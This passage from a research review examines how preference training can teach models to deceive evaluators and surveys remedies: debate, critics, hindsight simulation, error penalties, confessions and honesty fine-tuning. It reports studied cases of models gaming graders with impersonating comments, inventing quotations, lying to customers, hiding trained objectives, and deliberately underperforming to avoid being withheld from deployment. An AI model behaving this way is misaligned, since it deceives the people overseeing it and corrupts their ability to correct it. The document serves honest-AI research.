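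The length of training mattered too. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen all the data once, as the student began to learn the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on examples it hadn't trained on gave only about a third of that improvement. When the label errors were random, students often kept improving.

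*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Its bounds on the student's errors imply that the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that developers should avoid training the student for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so training that removes the disagreement also removes the improvement.

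None of this involved reinforcement learning, where the policy can search for answers that exploit the evaluator. Long training may have a similar effect in reinforcement learning, since the later checkpoint in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* was more sensitive than the earlier one to what it believed the grader rewarded.

### Clean labels on easy questions

If a model learns to repeat what its evaluators believe because some labels are wrong, developers could train it only on questions that evaluators reliably get right. The model would then have to generalize from those questions to answer truthfully when evaluators can't judge the answer.

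Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles that people find easy, then tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles well above the difficulty they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, adding harder examples generally raised accuracy even when every label was correct, though large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

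These are tests of skill more than honesty, because the right answer has no popular but false alternative. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, designed tests that include such an alternative. They trained reward models on one set of instructions and tested them on another, across 69 pairs of datasets. Each example contained a good response and a bad one, and the reward model had to pick the good one.

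The reward models seemed at first to generalise very well. One built on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-30B and trained only to judge Python programs picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, was 75% accurate on much harder ones.

The results were much worse in other tests, which separated following the instruction from qualities that usually go with it. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the reward models gave higher ratings to responses that repeated common misconceptions or made reasoning errors typical of humans. When a prompt prohibited answering in capitals but mentioned a $100 reward for doing so, the models often rated the answer in capitals higher. Yet they also rated accurate answers higher when the prompt explicitly called for an inaccurate one.

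So the reward models were following neither rule. A model that followed a rule of telling the truth would have rejected the misconceptions, and the labels hadn't taught these models to accept them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to favour a kind of person common in internet text, usually helpful and well informed but prone to common mistakes and open to temptation by money. Clean labels rule out a reward model that copies the evaluators' errors on the training questions, but many other rules still fit those questions equally well.

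The base model's existing tendencies strongly influenced the result, and training apparently reinforced good tendencies more easily than it replaced bad ones. Before any reward training, LLaMA-30B was tested by taking the response it assigned a higher likelihood as text to be its choice. On tests where this choice was usually right, the trained reward model tended to do well too (correlation 0.7). Across all the tests, the trained model made the same choice as the untrained one 70% of the time, but the right choice only 66% of the time.

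A reward model could produce this pattern by learning from its training data that unsurprising responses are usually better. Clymer and colleagues found that how well this shortcut worked on the training data only weakly predicted the later mistakes (correlation 0.2). They think training may pick up qualities more easily when they are common in the text the base model learned from, but they consider the evidence for this weak.

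Larger models generalised better in the first group of tests but, on average, no better in the tests designed to catch these failures. The comparison covers only 2023 models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, so the trend may not have continued.

### Truth that the model doesn't report

A model that has learned to give false answers may still represent the true ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this easy to test by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Bob stands in for an evaluator with known false beliefs.

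They then trained linear probes on the models' activations to recognise the right answer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeated the experiments on other kinds of network, explains that the probes learned only from prompts without Bob. The researchers tested whether the probes would still find the truth when the model was giving Bob's false answer.

Probes that read a model's internal activity usually found the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. The models had been trained to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probe performance was measured by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one. The best probe recovered 89% of the AUROC that the models' own answers lost when "Bob" appeared, and 75% on questions harder than any it had trained on. A separate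 method that looked for unusual internal activity distinguished untruthful from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These models had in effect learned both rules, and the name in the prompt determined which one they followed. They would have had to imitate Bob's errors more closely to score better on questions from him, yet most of what they knew remained readable. Reinforcement learning can apparently produce the same result, as it did in Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models.

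But the set-up made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew exactly where the false answers were and could train the probe on other data. In ordinary preference training, no keyword marks the questions that evaluators get wrong. A probe trained on some of those questions, with the evaluators' labels, could learn to detect what evaluators believe. Probes may also work less well on models that became misleading through training, as Wen and colleagues' unsuccessful test suggests.

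Researchers have also tried to find the truth without any labels, which would keep out the evaluators' mistakes. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, presents each question to the model once with "yes" and once with "no" as the answer. It then looks for a pattern in the activations that behaves like a probability, with the values for the two answers adding up to one.

Clymer and colleagues compared this with other methods, including several that use labels but read the model's activations, on the 15 hardest of their tests. They scored each method by how much it improved on the untrained choice, as a share of what the model was capable of. The best possible improvement was about 48%.

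| Method | Improvement on the 15 hardest tests | Improvement on tests designed to catch specific failures |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation-reading method (with labels) | 12% | 14% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 4% | 16% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4% | 9% |
| Random guessing | −1% | 8% |

Random guessing has a positive score in the last column because the untrained choice was worse than chance on many of those tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean labels barely beat random guessing. Contrast-consistent search scored highest in that column, but its advantage may not mean much, because it was only 53% accurate even when researchers applied it to the same kind of examples as those in the test. The best method for the hardest tests was still close to chance, or below it, on six of the 15.

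Consistency alone also may not be enough to identify the truth. A person who wrongly believes the blender can run for half an hour will also reject the claim that it can't, so their beliefs pass the same check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu make this point about the human simulator, which gives consistent answers because it looks for a consistent explanation of what a person would see. They propose examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, since a translator's consistency would come from the predictor's knowledge of the world and a simulator's from its model of a person. They find the idea promising but say they don't yet know how to define such a reason precisely or train for it.

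## Judging later or with help

Developers can make the truth easier for evaluators to find instead of looking for it inside the model. Evaluators can wait to see what happens to someone who follows the model's advice, or they can get help checking it. Neither method requires anyone to work out what evaluators believe, unlike the correction proposed by Lang and colleagues.

### Waiting for the outcome

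A customer who is told that a television has 8K resolution has no reason to complain at the time, but may have one after buying it and taking it home. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the paper in which shop assistants learned to make false claims about products, proposes collecting feedback at that later point, using a simulation instead of a real purchase.

Suppose the customer needs 8K and none of the three televisions on offer has it. One assistant claims that two of them do, and the customer buys one. Another admits that none does, and the customer leaves with nothing. An evaluator who compares the two conversations straight away will probably prefer the first assistant. With hindsight simulation, another language model, the world model, first simulates what happens next. In this case, the customer discovers that the television isn't 8K. The evaluator sees this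 outcome along with the conversation, and so has a reason to prefer the second assistant. The developers then train on the evaluator's choices with PPO or DPO as usual. They can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that a more persuasive lie doesn't lead to a better simulated outcome.

Hindsight covers only the consequences that arrive before the simulation ends. Suppose that each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before it, and that the reward at any one step can vary by at most R. After N steps of hindsight, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

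> γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 2, the limit is 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. A lie can still earn reward if its harm comes after the simulation ends.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on three kinds of feedback. Simulated customers then rated the service from −1 to 1. The customers' outcomes use the same scale as before, where 0 means the customer bought nothing.

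| When the evaluator judged | Customers' rating | Customers' outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

They also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Ten people used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price, and received replies the model had written in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

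| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor basis for training. People rated the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought.

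Llama-3.1-70B again supplied the training feedback in place of people. In a separate check, 30 people compared two shops' assistants in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama's choice every time. That's reassuring, but ten scenarios is a small sample.

Hindsight mainly raises the detection rate, q, because a bad purchase exposes the lie behind it. It probably does less to lower the false-alarm rate, f. A customer who goes home after hearing that no television has 8K may never learn that the assistant was right. Study participants who bought nothing received no further information. Real outcomes also depend on luck, so evaluators who judge by results will sometimes punish sound advice that turned out badly.

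The researchers also tested the trained models on tasks other than shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. A measure of how far its answers shifted with the user's preferences fell slightly with hindsight, from 0.685 to 0.667, and rose to 0.700 with immediate feedback. These tests measure accuracy and sycophancy, so they are only indirect evidence about lying.

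### When the simulation is wrong

The assistant's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger one, but using it still brought most of the benefit. According to the researchers, this is because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence those mistakes.

That argument doesn't cover a simulator with a fixed false belief. If it wrongly predicts that the blender can run for half an hour, the simulated customer makes soup without trouble and the lie earns a reward. The evaluator described earlier held false beliefs about five questions in 100. A simulator with the same beliefs would confirm them. One that was wrong about five other questions could correct the evaluator on the first five, but an evaluator who trusted it would then reward lies on the other five. A policy built from the same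 base model as the simulator might well predict which questions those are. The shopping experiments don't show how serious this problem is, because the researchers didn't examine whether the simulator's mistakes followed a pattern.

A simulation can also be correct but leave out information the evaluator needs. In the main experiments, the evaluator learned only about the product the customer had bought. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant's list included two that had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight claimed that the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal that the claim was false. The claim was a lie because it contradicted the assistant's list, though the researchers describe it as withholding information. An evaluator who learned about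 every product could catch it, but real customers rarely learn much about products they didn't buy.

### Written critiques

Evaluators who can't wait for an outcome can have another model look for faults in the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and rewarded the critic for reviews that contractors rated highly. The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

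The critic also helped with answers other than code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated flawless. When it raised a problem, they asked people to review the answer alongside the critique, and these people marked it down substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second evaluator gave similarly low marks to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had found a problem. It also doesn't show how many of the lower marks were deserved.

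Some of the bugs the critic reported probably weren't real problems, because it invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Contractors who started from the critic's review and edited it made fewer of these complaints than the critic alone, but more than contractors working without it. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance, but didn't know which setting would be best for training.

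Critiques are the reverse of appeals, since they recheck answers that the evaluator would have accepted. Suppose a critique exposes a share u of the lies the evaluator would have missed, and turns the evaluator against a share v of the truthful answers they would have accepted. Youden's index, J, then changes by

> u(1 − q) − v(1 − f)

For an evaluator with q = 0.8 and f = 0.1, critiques that expose 60% of the missed lies add 0.12 to q. They would cancel that gain if they also led the evaluator to reject more than about 13% of the truths it would otherwise accept. So critiques raise q but also raise f, and a good evaluator needs a more selective critic than a poor one.

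McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the improved judgements because they considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. A policy could learn to exploit those biases just as it exploits the evaluator's.

### Two models arguing

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the evaluator picks one answer. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent gains by exposing it.

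In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had evaluators answer questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. For comparison, other evaluators heard from a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

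Two later studies included people with false beliefs about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of their evaluators started with a false belief. The table shows the share of correct judgements with and without help.

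| Evaluators | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, unseen stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Language models, unseen stories | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, unfamiliar science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

When an evaluator has to choose between a true answer and a false one, each correct choice both accepts a truth and catches a lie. Debate therefore raises q and lowers f together. If the evaluator is right with probability a, then q is a, f is 1 − a, and

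> J = 2a − 1

In the last row, debate moves J from about −0.17 to 0.15, so training on these judgements would have favoured false answers on average without debate and true ones with it. But Carro and colleagues split 507 people across five experiments, and with roughly 100 people in each, the 57.6% accuracy with debate isn't clearly better than guessing. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test gives no reason to think this was more than chance. Their best result with people came from combining several evaluators' verdicts by weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

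A single adviser can mislead evaluators. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, when evaluators had the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer. When the evaluator was wrong and the adviser was right, 75% changed their minds. The adviser was therefore persuasive whether right or wrong, much like a policy defending its own answer in ordinary preference training. Among people with mainstream views, a correct judgement became incorrect in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

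Training selects for persuasiveness, so its effect on evaluators' accuracy matters. Khan and colleagues generated several arguments at a time and kept the ones that a model expected to be most convincing. This made model evaluators more accurate in debates, because the side with the right answer gained more from it, but less accurate when there was a single adviser. The debate result may depend on the verified quotations, because evaluators did worse without them, when a debater with the wrong answer could invent its own version of the story.

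Other kinds of help have been less successful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged questions that a language model already answered very accurately. No form of help had an overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

### Models as assisted evaluators

Debate is less reliable when the evaluator is a model. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Letting several model evaluators discuss a debate didn't significantly help. In panels of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

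*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether to accept the solution. In three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that help can raise q without raising f.

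The other two pairs didn't benefit. Their critics were no better than the evaluators at recognising wrong solutions, and the evaluators tended to summarise the critics' objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both problems before relying on a critic, though they acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that the first critique provided nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. None of these experiments involved training a policy on the verdicts.

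### Training on debated judgements

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without access to the right answers. The judge saw only the solution in the comparison run, but also saw a critique in the debate run. If a share r of the judge's votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r.

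Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert comments that impersonated the evaluator or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the evaluator's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver didn't develop the same tricks. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

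The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, since developers without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues had the evaluator compare two solutions, as in ordinary preference training, the policy learned to exploit the evaluator faster than when the evaluator judged one solution at a time.

The critic has an incentive to cause false alarms, because it earns 1 − r even when the solution is right. In one version it was told to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem. If the evaluator always sides with the critic, the solver learns nothing. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented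 this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues summarise the evaluator's performance in a single correlation, so their results don't show how much debate changed q and f separately.

They also measured only whether the final answers were right, and named deception as a subject for later work. Deception matters more here because a single network played both solver and critic. When they weakened the evaluator further, by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to short verdicts, the critic began inventing quotations from solutions and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The evaluator often accepted these claims. Training was then rewarding the same network for correct answers as solver and for lies as critic, and the experiments don't show which behavior would carry over to ordinary conversation.

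## Rewarding honesty separately from the quality of the answer

In ordinary preference training, each answer gets a single score, so warmth, confidence and apparent success can make up for dishonesty. Critics and debates help evaluators notice lies, but an evaluator may still mark down an honest "I don't know" or prefer a pleasing falsehood. Developers can reduce this tradeoff by changing what they reward.

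### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Suppose a customer asks how much a blender weighs, and the weight isn't in the assistant's records. If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A confident guess misrepresents how sure the assistant is, even though it isn't a lie about the weight.

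In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading is a main reason why models keep stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. They show that even a model trained on error-free text will have gaps. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so the incentive can affect even a model that was never trained on the benchmarks.

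The proposed repair is a penalty for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose L points and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects

> p − (1 − p) · L

from answering, which is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, developers set

> L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The rule is the same one used in Bottman and Oblomkov's maths runs, solved for confidence instead of the penalty.

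Exams have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes and a model can't otherwise tell which threshold the grader is using. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions. They used a simple check against made-up answers, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows the effect when the questions didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

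| Model | Right answers, without → with the check | Wrong answers, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. The check raised every model's score when the questions stated a penalty of 1 point.

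Stating the penalty made the models abstain more often, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers didn't train any models with these penalties, so it's still unclear how well a model would learn the right threshold from reward.

Such training would also need a grader who can recognise wrong answers. Suppose the grader catches a share q of them and rejects a share f of right ones, at random. Answering pays when the chance of acceptance is above t, which works out as

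> p > (t − (1 − q)) / J

provided J is above zero. With t = 0.75, q = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the threshold barely moves, to 79%. If q drops to 0.5, it falls to 62.5%. A grader who misses more than three-quarters of wrong answers makes guessing pay at any confidence at all. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed roughly four in five of the texts that contained factual errors, so a penalty based on their verdicts would probably have taught a model to guess.

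### A second output, graded only for honesty

Rewarding "I don't know" does nothing to stop an assistant that has the blender's test record and lies about it, because that assistant isn't unsure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for this case. Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a report on its own shortcomings, which they call a confession.

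The model first answers the user as usual, and a reward model scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on. A system message then asks for a confession. The confession must list every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score is used only to train the confession and doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

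If the shop's assistant tells the customer that the blender can run for half an hour, the answer may earn its usual reward for pleasing the evaluator. The assistant can then earn a second reward by reporting that its answer contradicted the test record, and the report doesn't reduce the first reward.

The grader of confessions judges the model's account and the evidence the model gives for it, and doesn't need a list of known violations. Developers can therefore request confessions on any training task, including those where nobody knows the right answer.

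However, the model is still rewarded for the lie. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour and says they don't prevent it. If developers began to lower an answer's reward whenever the model confessed, the model would again have an incentive to hide its lies.

### Missed and false confessions

The researchers tested the model on situations unlike those in training, designed to provoke misbehaviour such as breaking instructions, inventing facts and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

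The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the research, reports that in 11 of the 12 tests the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. That is much less impressive than the 4.4% suggests, though it is a minimum.

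OpenAI attributes most missed confessions to confusion, for instance when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. By the definitions used for lying, many of these missed confessions would be errors rather than lies.

The text of OpenAI's announcement gives no average for false confessions, in which a model admits to something it didn't do. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that when the model had behaved well, it usually either said so or didn't mention the misbehaviour in question. This was already true before confession training.

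False confessions can be common in other models. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. For four of the traits, it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the 40 questions about each, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Some of these confessions may be partly true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations.

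Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to say it wasn't sure whether it had misbehaved. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to give a definite verdict in the required format, rather than learning to stop denying misbehaviour outright.

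Results got worse on one test, in which a model could avoid being kept from deployment by deliberately scoring below 50%. In most of the missed cases the researchers inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Its reason makes the behaviour deceptive, so an overseer who read only the confession could mistake the deception for ordinary failure.

A monitor can also look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In many of the follow-up tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with that reasoning, but those tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which isn't what confessions are for. Confessions also worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions in a confession prompt and still leave out problems nobody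 thought to ask about.

A related method trains a model to report its own misbehavior while it is working. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it covertly misbehaved, which reduced undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

### When the confession's grader misses lies

A model that can fool the grader of its answers might also fool the grader of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept this, but expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the confession reward. They imagine a programming task so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a program that doesn't work, so trickery earns more reward on average. Suppose the model could also trick the confession's grader half the time by denying what it did. Admitting the trick earns more than denying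 it as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time. It probably will, because the model can point to the exact trick, and checking a fault that someone has pointed out is usually much easier than finding it.

In terms of J, a confession is a new statement whose q and f can be quite different from those of the original answer. The method needs only a grader who accepts admissions more often than denials, even if that grader misses some false denials.

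The researchers tested this by using a weaker model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the grader increasingly accepted answers that broke the rule. Yet the same grader's rewards made the confessions more honest, until the model admitted to nearly all its violations.

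This result is encouraging, but the task suits the argument unusually well because anyone can confirm a wrong word count by looking at the sentence. A subtle bias in a long analysis, or a deliberately weak piece of research, is hard to confirm even after the model has described it.

Suppose the grader accepts 98% of denials of a hidden fault, because it almost never finds the fault itself, but only 95% of admissions, because it sometimes misunderstands the explanation. Denying the fault then earns more reward than admitting it, and J is −0.03. A confession that lists a few real but trivial faults and leaves out the serious one might do as well as a complete denial.

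Developers could respond by giving the grader more computing time than the model, or by punishing concealment heavily when the grader discovers it. In the example, a discovered denial would have to cost more than 1.5 points to make admission the better choice:

> 0.98 − 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.95

If the grader detected only one false denial in 1,000, the penalty would have to be more than 49 points. A penalty that large could also teach the model to confess to things it hadn't done, in case the grader mistook an honest denial for a lie.

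A model could also act like Christiano, Cotra and Xu's human simulator and confess only what the grader might find. On faults like wrong word counts, its confessions would look the same as honest ones. To tell them apart, developers could create opportunities to cheat that the grader would otherwise miss, and reward the model for reporting them. They would then depend on the model being just as honest about cheating in situations they hadn't set up.

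### How far honesty training carries over

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this kind of generalisation in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They compared methods for making dishonest models honest, using versions of Claude in five settings, and excluded any method that required knowing the truth about the test questions.

| Setting | What the model conceals | Why it does so |
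|---|---|---|
| Role-play under pressure | Facts it knows or has in its prompt | Its assigned role gives it a reason to lie |
| Harmful questions | Right answers to multiple-choice questions | The user seems to intend harm |
| Secret instruction | An encrypted instruction it can read and follow | Researchers trained it to deny knowing the instruction |
| Password | Its ability to solve maths problems | Researchers trained it to do worse without a password |
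| Hidden goal | An aim of exploiting the biases of reward models | Researchers trained it not to reveal the aim |

The best method was simple fine-tuning on honest answers. The researchers generated about 10,000 system prompts that told an assistant to deceive. One, for example, told it to advise users on cars and play down serious faults. In some training examples, a user asks the assistant whether it has deceptive instructions, and it says yes. In others, it has already told the user not to worry about a grinding brake, and it admits when asked that this was a lie. The researchers didn't have to detect these lies because they knew which prompts had caused them.

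Training on these examples raised the average rate of honest answers in the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that put the model in an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on code, general instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the models weren't just forgetting their training to lie. The starting rate was low partly because the harmful questions were chosen so that the model answered none of them honestly.

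The gains varied by setting. The best combination reached about 80% or more in the first three settings. In the password setting, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. The hidden goal was the hardest to get the model to reveal, with honest answers 36% of the time after fine-tuning and 10% with prompting. The researchers were also least sure what the model knew in this setting, because it would have to know something about itself.

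Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, had much more success uncovering hidden objectives after training models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. By questioning these models, they identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of accusations that are correct, so a score of 0.98 means both were at least 96%. How a model acquired its objective, and how thoroughly it learned to conceal it, may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

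More complicated methods did worse in Anthropic's comparison. Adding random noise to the models' activations helped only in the password setting. Adding a direction associated with honesty helped somewhat, but less than fine-tuning. The researchers also tried to train an honest persona separate from the usual assistant. Like a confession, the persona would have its own output. This approach worked no better than ordinary honesty training. The persona still lied at times, and training it also made the usual assistant more honest, so the two weren't really separate.

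*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest persona in a small set of additional weights, which developers switch off while the main model answers. Training the persona therefore can't change the main model's answers, whereas confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers.

Wang and colleagues had less success improving lie detection. Asking the dishonest model whether a quoted conversation contained falsehoods already gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking the honesty-trained version raised this to 0.88. Linear probes on the models' activations did badly in early tests, and the researchers dropped them.

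The 0.82 probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had trained some of the models to lie but not to defend the same lies in other contexts, as a more consistent deceiver would. Admissions also weren't always reliable. When the researchers had the password-locked model continue its own conversations, it described 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its right ones.

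Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that an honest version of a model could judge the original's answers during training when no person could check them. They didn't test this and are unsure whether it would be practical. At an AUROC of 0.88, the detector still ranks an honest answer as more suspicious than a lie in about one comparison in eight.
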